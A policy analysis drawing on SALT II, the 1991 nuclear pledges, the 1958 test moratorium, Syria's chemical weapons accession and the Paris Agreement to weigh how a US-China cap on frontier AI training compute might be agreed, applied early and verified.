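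The commission could carry on because it belonged to a treaty with no end date. A parent treaty on AI could likewise include a joint commission and outlast any particular compute cap. The commission's confidentiality rule might also be worth copying. Neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed, and Buchheim thought this made the discussions more candid. AI companies would presumably want similar protection before they let a rival government ask questions about their training runs.

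### SALT II in the Senate

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The treaty would have run until the end of 1985. It capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. Within that total it set lower limits, including 1,200 launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, of which no more than 820 could be on land. It also allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. In May Carter had told a group of editors that the vote on the treaty was perhaps the most important sitting senators would face (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*).

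The treaty's equal ceilings did not win over its critics. *SALT II*, by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, summarised each side's assumptions. Supporters believed that the two arsenals were about equal, so small differences did not matter, while opponents believed that the United States was falling behind and that even small differences mattered. In the autumn of 1979 a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba further damaged the treaty's prospects, although the Foreign Relations Committee still voted to send it to the full Senate. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never took the treaty up again.

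Accounts differ on why the Senate never ratified SALT II. The History.com article *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty* gives the common explanation, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though it concedes that even supporters of arms control had little enthusiasm for the treaty. President Reagan said in his statement of 27 May 1986 that the treaty was "clearly headed for defeat" before Carter asked the Senate to wait (Reagan Library, 1986). He also noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee had considered it unequal and, in important provisions, impossible to verify. Reagan had long opposed the treaty, so he is not a neutral witness, and there was no floor vote to check his claim against.

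SALT II was probably short of 67 votes before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though not certain to lose. The treaty had been with the Senate for more than six months, and Carter thought the vote so important that he had every reason to seek it if he knew he would win. The delay is only weak evidence, since New START took even longer and passed. The Moscow Treaty may be a better comparison. The US invasion of Iraq delayed it in the Russian parliament by only two months, so an invasion by the other party can delay a treaty that has secure support without killing it. Most likely, Carter still needed some undecided senators and could not win them over after the invasion of Afghanistan.

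Carter would have needed fewer senators if he had used a joint resolution, as Nixon had in 1972, but he would have had a hard time defending the choice. Rogers had justified the 1972 joint resolution by saying that a full treaty would follow, and a speaker in that year's Senate debate described the Interim Agreement as an obligation "to be solidified and expanded in treaty form" (Congressional Record). Since SALT II was that treaty, it was expected to go through the Senate as one. If Congress approved an interim compute cap with the same expectation, the agreement replacing it could still need a two-thirds Senate vote when the cap expired.

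### How both sides observed an unratified treaty

Carter's request left SALT II signed but not in force. Each government still had a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. The Reagan administration told Moscow in 1981 that it did not intend to ratify. In Linhard and Kraemer's view, this ended even that duty and left only political commitments to support the limits.

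Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" (Los Angeles Times, 1985), but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it or the expired Interim Agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He later said he wanted to create a good atmosphere for new talks on reducing strategic arms. The limits thus survived the election of a president who had opposed them, even though they rested only on a political commitment.

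The limits were easier to keep because they were loose. When Carter signed SALT II, the United States had 550 land-based launchers for missiles with several warheads and the Soviet Union about 600, and the treaty allowed each of them 820, so complying required little until forces grew. Satellites also helped, because each side could use them to count most of the other's launchers. A compute cap would lack that second advantage, so SALT probably overstates how well an informal cap would hold.

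The ceilings eventually required some sacrifice. In June 1985, a new Trident submarine was about to take the United States past one of them. Reagan's senior advisers disagreed about what to do, and he decided to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine to stay within the limits. A Soviet government statement still accused the United States of "crawling" out of the treaty by degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

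Soviet behaviour is harder to judge. In 1986 Reagan criticised the treaty, complaining that Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of both the 820 and the 1,200 ceilings. This could also mean that the ceilings were working, since Soviet forces had not exceeded them. By Reagan's figures, Soviet warheads rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 after 1979, because the treaty did not limit their total number.

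Informal observance also left out the treaty's main reduction. Ratification would have required the Soviet Union to reduce its forces to 2,250 launchers and bombers. When American officials accused it in December 1985 of exceeding the limits, they compared its forces with 2,504, the number it had when the treaty was signed. The two sides had kept only a freeze at roughly the old levels. A government can keep a promise not to build more weapons without acknowledging a legal obligation, but it is much harder to justify at home destroying 250 working weapons under a treaty that the other side has refused to ratify.

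The Soviet total was also disputed. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, objected that the public version of the American report left out Soviet steps to dismantle old missile launchers and Bison bombers. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, officials answered that the secret version covered these steps and that the Soviet total was still slightly too high. The remaining disagreement was over whether the Soviet Union had converted some of the Bisons into refuelling aircraft. One American official called the American report a "political document" that gave an unbalanced picture.

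Other charges were more serious. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union was deploying a second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one, and was encrypting the radio data from missile tests in a way that impeded verification. Reagan's promise depended on Soviet restraint, and he decided for himself whether the Soviet Union had shown enough. Some conservatives thought such conditions essential. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* argued in 1985 that unconditional compliance would give Moscow no reason to comply. That was a reasonable argument, but a conditional promise also makes every disputed violation a possible reason to leave.

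### The decision to exceed the limits

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would plan its forces around the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. Two more Poseidon submarines were due to retire, which would keep the country within SALT II for some months. Near the end of the year the Air Force was due to equip a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. SALT II set a combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and Reagan said he would exceed it without dismantling anything to compensate.

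Reagan did not have to give Moscow notice, but his timetable gave it about six months, the notice period the Interim Agreement had required while it was in force. His decision also came almost five months after SALT II would have expired. Ratifying SALT II would have made its limits binding and brought the reductions it required, but would not by itself have made the limits last longer than the informal promises did.

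In a later directive, Reagan gave Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason for his decision (Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). The White House paper by Linhard and Kraemer shows that other considerations mattered too, at least for SALT I. White House staff had focused so heavily on SALT II that they were unsure what the decision meant for the older agreement. The two officials advised that the United States was legally free to drop it. They expected American forces to stay below its submarine limit until 1989, so keeping it would have required no American reductions for three years. They still recommended dropping it, partly because it let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, which had been Jackson's objection in 1972. Reagan agreed the same day in a note on a staff memorandum, ending a freeze that had lasted fourteen years, nearly nine of them without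 legal force.

Leaving the limits also put verification at risk. The classified order behind the announcement, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, directed the Defense Department to reduce the information available about important strategic programmes and to keep open the option of encrypting American test data, the practice for which Reagan was publicly criticising Moscow. The order exempted the new Trident missile and forbade any public statement about the plan. Cooperation on monitoring had helped each side trust the limits, and without them each had less reason to let the other observe its weapons programmes.

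In July the administration offered a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission to answer Soviet questions about the decision (Djerejian 1986, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian on the Soviet*; American compliance record). Reagan had also promised in May that the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. The public version of this promise applied only if the threat did not change significantly, a condition absent from the classified order. The next binding limits on these weapons came with START I, more than eight years later.

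## The reciprocal nuclear pledges of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced on television on 27 September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts. The two presidents signed no agreement, and their speeches are still the main record of what they promised. The informal promises that kept the SALT II limits in effect, by contrast, referred to a text that both governments had signed.

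Arms control specialists call those speeches and a second round in January 1992 the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as reciprocal, unilateral political commitments that neither side can verify. It estimates that they still took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date.

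### What each president promised

The pledges mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons. These include artillery shells and mines. Sokov's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)* also includes land-based missiles with a range below 500 km and air- or sea-launched weapons with a range below 600 km. The table is based on *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

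| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Bring home and destroy | Destroy | Stop production |
| Nuclear mines | No pledge | Destroy | Stop production |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove in normal circumstances, destroy many | Remove and store, destroy some | Destroy a third of sea-based weapons |
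| Air defence warheads | No pledge | Store centrally, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Other air-launched weapons | No pledge | No pledge | Destroy half, store the rest if the US reciprocated |

Bush said the United States would make its cuts whatever Moscow did, and invited Gorbachev to "go down this road with us". He telephoned Gorbachev the same day to tell him about the cuts in advance. Gorbachev told Bush about his own cuts by telephone on 5 October, according to declassified transcripts described in History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Gorbachev also declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests and planned to cut the Soviet armed forces by 700,000 people, according to a document in the diary manuscript of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev.

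In January 1992 Bush announced more unilateral cuts, this time mainly to long-range forces. Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's arms control commitments a month earlier, and Boris Yeltsin repeated Gorbachev's pledges and added to them.

### How many weapons, and how fast

In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. Gorbachev's pledges covered almost 75 percent of that arsenal, according to the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991). That would be between 9,000 and 16,000 warheads, so the figure of 17,000 for both countries is very rough.

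The United States completed its withdrawals by early July 1992, about nine months after Bush's speech. On 21 December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992. The Soviet Union dissolved four days later, but all three met the deadline. START I, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed two months before the pledges, did not enter into force until 29 months after the withdrawals ended.

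Destroying the weapons took much longer, and the United States finished in 2003. It withdrew and destroyed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, along with all its nuclear depth bombs.

### Why they did not negotiate a treaty

After Soviet officials failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush began discussing with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, how to use the opportunity. He wanted fast action on short-range, or tactical, weapons because he worried about instability in the Soviet republics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. Zarimpas's *Tactical nuclear weapons* treats these weapons' small size, mobility and decentralised command as a clear security threat. These traits made them the weapons most likely to go missing as the Soviet Union disintegrated.

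The same features would have slowed a treaty. SALT had limited launchers, which satellites could count. But a gun that fires nuclear shells can also fire ordinary ones, so a gun count is a poor guide to how many nuclear shells exist. Inspectors would have had to enter the warhead stores, and the two governments had never agreed to that in a treaty.

Time was also short. The Soviet Union dissolved 81 days after Gorbachev's reply, and of the arms control treaties compared earlier, only the Limited Test Ban Treaty took less time than that to enter into force after signature. Even if a finished treaty had been ready to sign on 5 October, Gorbachev's government would probably have ceased to exist before the treaty took effect.

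In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter call the pledges the most relevant example of reductions that an executive can make without its legislature. Gorbachev had less freedom than Bush, because many of the weapons were in republics that were breaking away. The document in Chernyaev's manuscript mentions a planned committee with Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to oversee the cuts, and approval by the State Council, which included Gorbachev and the republics' leaders. In November the CIA still doubted that he could carry out his promises and expected him to ask for American help.

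### What the speeches left unsettled

The speeches did not define their terms. "Eliminating" a warhead could mean dismantling it or only taking it away from the troops, and the two governments have done little since to clarify which they meant. They also set up no inspections, so each has had to rely on its own intelligence and on whatever the other chose to announce.

Russia has announced its cuts as percentages. In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia had cut tactical weapons by 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defence troops and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. These figures are close to what Yeltsin promised. For the ground forces, however, Verkhovtsev said the commitment was to remove the weapons, whereas Gorbachev had promised to destroy them. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry claimed an overall cut of 75 percent. That would leave 3,000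 weapons based on the low estimate for 1991, or 5,400 based on the high one, though the Arms Control Association put Russia's holdings in 2017 at only about 1,850.

The main dispute is over Russia's pledge to give up all nuclear warheads for its ground forces. In 2020 the United States concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by it. The evidence included statements by Russian officers going back to the 1990s and the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Russia held that the pledges were not legally binding but remained "relevant".

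American judgments have not been consistent either. Officials publicly questioned Russia's record between 2004 and 2006, but the government's 2017 compliance report did not repeat their concerns. A report issued after the critical finding of 2020 found that Russia was meeting its pledges, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia still had the Iskander, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) leaves the subject to a separate report to the Senate, and the 2025 edition lists no chapter on it. Inspections would let both governments know what Russia has, though they might still disagree about what Gorbachev meant.

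The United States did not reverse its cuts over the dispute, and no American president rebuilt the nuclear artillery in response to Russia keeping the Iskander. The United States had kept some options, however. Bush's pledge on naval weapons applied only in "normal circumstances", and the navy held nuclear cruise missiles for its submarines until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them.

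The pledges also led to no further limits on tactical weapons. In 1997 the two governments agreed to explore such measures, without result. In 2005 Russia made new talks conditional on the United States withdrawing its remaining nuclear bombs from Europe, which the pledges had not covered. The speed of the 1991 pledges may have made further limits harder to reach, because the most urgent problem was gone and neither side had a treaty body in which to raise the rest.

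### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

An earlier pair of parallel promises began nearly as fast and then collapsed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain carried on. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union did not test. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, then stopped after two more tests in the first days of November, about ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer.

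The halt lasted 34 months. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Two months later it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

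Soviet scientists must have started preparing well before the announcement. The United States managed an underground test two weeks later but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. The sudden end therefore favoured the Soviet Union. The diplomats in Geneva had not settled the argument over inspections in the 34 months, and the 1963 treaty avoided it.

The test moratoria of the 1990s were no more binding, yet they held much longer. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that Moscow declared a moratorium in 1991 and the United States stopped testing in 1992, while France and China tested until 1996. In 1961 the Soviet Union had cited French tests as one reason to resume testing, but in the 1990s neither Moscow nor Washington treated other countries' tests as a reason to start again.

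I suspect the main difference from 1961 was that the two militaries had less need to test, though the end of the Cold War must also have helped. Both were still developing new warheads in 1961, but they had mature designs by the 1990s. According to the U.S. State Department, the heads of the American weapons laboratories have advised for more than twenty years that the arsenal works without test explosions.

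### Parallel pledges on AI training

The 1991 pledges followed the same pattern, working best for weapons that their owners were ready to give up. After the Eastern bloc broke up, nuclear artillery in Germany had few plausible targets, and the United States gave it up. It kept the aircraft bombs that NATO still wanted in Europe. Russia seems to have kept warheads for the one army missile it still valued.

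Frontier AI training fails this test because the United States and China both want more capable models, for economic as well as military reasons. A pledge to stop training above some amount of compute would therefore resemble the 1958 moratorium more than the 1991 withdrawals.

Bush could also act without waiting for Gorbachev's answer because the United States would have lost little by scrapping its nuclear artillery, even if the Soviet Union had kept all of its own. By contrast, a government that stops training AI models while its rival continues in secret could lose a great deal. If AI time horizons double every four months, eight months of undetected cheating would give the rival's models a time horizon about four times as long.

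Each government would therefore probably make its pledge conditional on the other's, and the other might not respond. After New START expired, Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits if the United States did. When asked whether the two countries had a "gentlemen's agreement" to do this, a State Department official said he knew of none, according to the news report *State Department Official*.

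Another difference is that Bush and Gorbachev were giving orders to their own armed forces, whereas private companies train most frontier models.

Of the conditions present in 1991, a shared fear of losing control is the most likely to recur with AI. Bush announced the American pledges five weeks after the Moscow coup failed, and a serious AI accident might change what both governments want just as abruptly. Parallel pledges would be quick enough for such a moment. Officials could improve on 1991 by agreeing in advance on what counts as a training run and what data each side will publish, even if their leaders then announce the limits separately.

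A pause that both sides expect to be temporary might be worth having even without such an accident. The 1958 moratorium shows that rivals who want a capability can hold back for 34 months, which would be a very long time in AI. But data centres would stay busy with other work during a pause, so either side could resume training within days. That would make leaving the pause easier, but it would also reduce the advantage of leaving first, since the other side could quickly follow.

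Narrower pledges look more promising, provided they cover things that neither government much wants. The obvious candidate is a pledge to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since the United States and China have already made matching statements about it. Both might also give up models designed to help make biological weapons, weapons that could harm their own populations as easily as an enemy's. Such pledges could start as quickly as the withdrawals of 1991, but they would have almost no effect on the general race to train more capable models.

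## Provisional application: Syria's chemical weapons in 2013

Under provisional application, governments agree to carry out a treaty, or part of one, as a legal obligation before it enters into force. A limit can then take effect quickly, as the 1991 pledges did, and also be legally binding, which they were not. In September 2013 Syria offered to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. A little over nine months later, the last of the chemicals it had declared left the country.

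### Agreeing to start early

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The article does not explain what legal effect provisional application has. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, fills this gap and several others. The guide is not binding, but it mostly describes existing rules.

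The simplest method is a treaty clause that starts provisional application on signature or on a fixed date. States can also use a separate treaty, a decision of an international organisation, or a declaration by one state that the others accept. States need not apply the whole treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, lets a state provisionally apply only the two articles that set out which arms exports it must refuse. In 1996 the parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe provisionally applied parts of a new agreement for a fixed period of six and a half months.

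Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application is binding under international law, which makes it firmer than the parallel statements that kept the SALT I freeze going after 1977. But by default, a state can end it simply by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission considered a default notice period and decided against it, partly to keep the mechanism flexible. A government that was applying a compute cap provisionally could therefore leave immediately unless the treaty required advance notice.

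### Syria's accession and the removal of its stockpile

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. The Syrian government denied responsibility, and the United States threatened air strikes. Most of the dates in the table come from *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), a decision by the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention.

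| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2013 | Chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta |
| 12 September | Syria tells the UN that it intends to apply the Convention provisionally |
| 14 September | The United States and Russia agree on a framework; Syria formally joins the Convention and declares that it will apply it at once |
| 19 September | Syria hands over a first list of its weapons and sites |
| 27 September | The OPCW sets a timetable for destruction, and the Security Council makes it binding |
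| 1 October | Deadline for the first inspections |
| 14 October | The Convention enters into force for Syria |
| 1 November | Deadline for destroying production and filling equipment |
| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave Syria |

In their *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the American and Russian governments set target dates for the work. They could not bind Syria by agreeing with each other, so they also promised to propose an OPCW decision and a Security Council resolution. Both bodies acted thirteen days later. The OPCW's decision gave inspectors the right to enter any site in Syria and required the OPCW's executive council to meet within 24 hours of any report of delay.

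The legal basis for applying the Convention provisionally to Syria was a little uncertain. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. The head of the OPCW treated Syria's declaration as a request and passed it on to the other parties, none of which objected. The Commission cites this case as an example of provisional application by declaration, yet its own commentary says that other states must accept a declaration expressly, so silence is not enough. The OPCW's decision of 27 September probably strengthens the legal basis, since it stressed that provisional application gave the Convention "immediate effect" for Syria. Even so, the OPCW (2013) invited Syria to that meeting as "a State not Party". No government had a reason to challenge the arrangement. A treaty capping compute could avoid the problem by including a clause that allows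 provisional application.

Provisional application saved thirty days at most, because the Convention would have bound Syria on 14 October anyway. Those days mattered in a civil war, and Syria used some of them to disclose its weapons. But most of the speed had other causes. The Convention had been in force since 1997, so the rules and a trained inspectorate already existed. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, faced no independent legislature. A commentary published with the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) judged that the threat of strikes left him little choice but to cooperate. To limit AI, the United States and China would have to write new rules and train new inspectors, and neither could plausibly threaten the other with air strikes.

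### The weapons Syria did not declare

On 23 June 2014 the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Statement on the complete removal of declared chemical weapons materials* (2014) announced that the removal was complete, although twelve production facilities had not yet been destroyed. A month later the OPCW (2014) reported that all 1,300 tonnes removed from Syria had reached destruction facilities abroad, including 600 tonnes taken aboard the American ship *Cape Ray*.

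The OPCW could vouch only for what Syria had declared, as the blog Al-Bab (2025) points out. On the day the last shipment left, US Secretary of State John Kerry expressed concern about reports of systematic chlorine attacks, according to the Arms Control Association. The OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. In 2021 it took away Syria's voting rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

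Much of the hidden programme came to light only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government gave inspectors full access. Syria had named 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more (Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors have found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. In June 2026 the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the old declaration (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

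This record is weak evidence against provisional application, because Assad's government went on hiding weapons after the Convention came fully into force for Syria in October 2013. The inspections started from Syria's own list, and although inspectors could legally go anywhere, they had to know where to look. A register of computing clusters would have the same weakness. A very large data centre is much harder to hide than 42 bombs, but a government could spread a secret project over many smaller sites and leave them off the register.

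### Binding states through the Security Council

In *Resolution 2118* (2013), the UN Security Council ordered Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision. The resolution cited Article 25 of the UN Charter, which obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, so it did not depend on Syria's consent and no legislature had to ratify it. It also required every UN member, including countries with no part in the crisis, to prohibit the procurement of chemical weapons from Syria.

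In the resolution, the Council said it would respond to violations with measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), Kerry called the text legally binding, while the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that it did not come under Chapter VII and allowed no coercion. Both descriptions were fair, because any penalty needed a further vote, which Russia could veto. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

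The United States and China are also permanent members with a veto, so the Council can bind them only if neither objects. If they agreed on a compute cap and took it to the Council, the US president could vote for it without returning to the Senate, which approved the Charter in 1945. The cap would bind every other UN member at once, which would address the worry that training would move to third countries. Unlike the CTBT, it would not give 44 states a veto. It would also be hard to leave, because unless the resolution had an expiry date, ending it would take another resolution, which the other government could block.

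These advantages make the route more attractive than its rarity in discussions of AI might suggest. But either government could break the cap and then veto any penalty, and Russia, Britain and France could each veto the resolution itself. The resolution also wouldn't bind American companies without domestic law. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets a president carry out the Council's economic sanctions, but these concern dealings with foreign countries, not training runs inside the United States.

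### Treaties that started in part

New START's protocol lists provisions that the United States and Russia applied from the day they signed the treaty in April 2010, covering groundwork such as exchanging information. The provisions on weapons limits and on-site inspections did not apply until the treaty was in force. Inspections under START I had stopped when that treaty expired in December 2009, and the new ones began only in April 2011. Provisional application therefore did not prevent a sixteen-month gap in which neither side could inspect the other's missile bases.

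The states that signed the CTBT did not apply it provisionally, but they went further in one respect by setting up a preparatory commission in 1996 to build its monitoring network. The plan calls for 337 stations and laboratories, most of which now operate, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. For AI, the equivalent would be to start building and testing monitoring tools as soon as the two governments signed, or earlier, since this technical work doesn't require either government to accept a cap.

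A provisional arrangement can last for decades, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did. Governments negotiated it in 1947, and eight of them, including the United States, agreed to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948. They expected it to become part of a new International Trade Organization, but in 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking congressional approval for that organization. GATT never formally entered into force. Its members applied it provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995, although any of them could have left on 60 days' notice.

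GATT lasted partly because its members gained from each other's lower tariffs. It also required little of their legislatures, because a large part of its rules applied only as far as existing national laws allowed. A trade agreement can be useful even if it leaves old laws in place, but a compute cap with the same wording would leave companies free to train as before if no existing American law limits training.

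### What could start at signature

In American practice, a promise to apply a treaty early is an executive agreement, so the president needs the usual domestic authority for each part that takes effect before the Senate votes. A future Senate vote does not provide that authority.

A president who promised too much could also leave the United States bound to China by a cap that American courts would not enforce against any company. Under the Commission's guide, a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law, and its consent stands unless giving it manifestly violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance. The guide allows governments to prevent this problem by agreeing in advance that domestic law limits what they will apply, but China would then need to know a good deal about American law to tell what the United States had agreed to apply.

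An AI agreement could be divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the agreement | Could it start at signature? |
|---|---|
| A joint commission to settle definitions and methods of measurement | Yes, under the president's own powers |
| Exchange of data that the governments already hold | Yes, with protection for company secrets |
| Notification of large training runs | Yes for government laboratories; for companies, only if they volunteer or existing law requires them to report |
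| Registration of computing clusters | The same |
| Foreign inspection of private data centres | Probably not without the owners' consent or a new statute |
| A cap on private training runs | Probably not without a statute, unless existing powers stretch that far |

The parts that could start early are useful mainly for verification. They might help a compute cap avoid the long delay that measurement problems caused for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. If American and Chinese officials began comparing methods for measuring training compute on the day of signature, the Senate could judge the cap with some evidence. Senators might still resent an early start, but a fixed end date like the one in the 1996 European agreement would reassure them that the president was not trying to make their vote irrelevant. Even after that date, neither government could take back data it had already handed over.

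The cap itself is harder to apply early, even if one side is able to. China would probably not restrain its developers from the day of signature while American companies kept training and waited to see what Congress did.

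## The Paris Agreement as an executive agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change is the main modern example of how much a president can promise without Congress. Nearly 200 countries adopted it in December 2015. It is a binding treaty in international law, but President Obama joined it as an executive agreement, without a vote in either house. China joined by ratification on the same day as the United States. Each party must set a target for its greenhouse gas emissions, but has no legal duty to meet it.

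### Drafting around the Senate

In 1992 the Senate unanimously approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which commits its parties to act on emissions and report them. The first Bush administration told senators it expected to send them any later protocol with emission targets, and the Foreign Relations Committee recorded a similar expectation in its report. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution objecting to any agreement that set no targets for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted later that year, set binding targets for developed countries only. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

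Obama faced a Republican Congress. Seven months before the Paris conference, Bodansky (2015) examined what a president could accept alone in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*. He concluded that the president would be on firmer legal ground if the agreement built on the 1992 convention and could be carried out under existing US law, contained no binding emissions cap or new binding financial commitments, and limited any binding duties to procedural ones.

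The final text fits this description closely. Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" a target that it "intends to achieve", and must submit a new one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures to meet the target, report its emissions regularly and let experts review its reports. A committee oversees compliance but may not punish anyone. The 1992 convention already required parties to act on emissions, report on them and accept international review, and a president can exchange information with foreign governments even without it. For domestic measures, Obama relied on existing statutes, above all the Clean Air Act, which the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 covers greenhouse gases.

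Even the Paris Agreement's title was chosen with the US Senate in mind. According to Wirth (2016, *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code*), governments had understood since before the 2009 Copenhagen conference that calling the next text a "protocol" would complicate American participation. The European Union and Norway had offered binding targets of their own, but the agreement gives every country's target the same non-binding status.

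### "Shall" and "should"

On the last day of the conference, the French hosts released a final draft saying that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Earlier drafts had worded this differently. Lederman (2015) explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that "shall" would have created a legal obligation, which the American delegates apparently thought would need approval from the Senate or both houses of Congress. Secretary of State John Kerry said the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed.

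Reopening the text was risky, because India and other countries wanted late changes too. The French avoided this by declaring "shall" a typographical mistake and replacing it with "should". "Nobody's buying that," said the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*, but the conference adopted the agreement.

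Wirth thinks the Americans may have been too cautious, because to "undertake" a target need not mean accepting a legal duty to meet it. He also argues that Obama could have made the American target binding without a vote. The target was to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, had found that existing law gave the executive enough power to reach it. Bodansky was more doubtful, because no US law set an economy-wide cap, and earlier presidents had used their own authority for environmental agreements that matched existing law, such as the 2013 convention on mercury.

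Later events support Bodansky's caution. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, Obama's main rule on power plant emissions. If the target had been binding, the United States would have had a legal duty to other countries to meet it, even as its own courts made that harder. The same could happen with a compute cap if a president promised one based on a reading of an old statute and a company then challenged that reading in court.

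### Whether the Senate should have voted

Critics said Obama was evading the Senate because he knew he would lose there. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precedent on Environmental Pacts* (2016) points out that the United States gave the UN an instrument of "acceptance", while all 25 other countries that had joined by then gave instruments of "ratification". This is a weak argument, since the agreement treats ratification, acceptance and approval as equivalent. Critics have a better argument in the assurances of 1992, but those concerned binding targets, which Paris lacks, and a committee report does not have the force of law.

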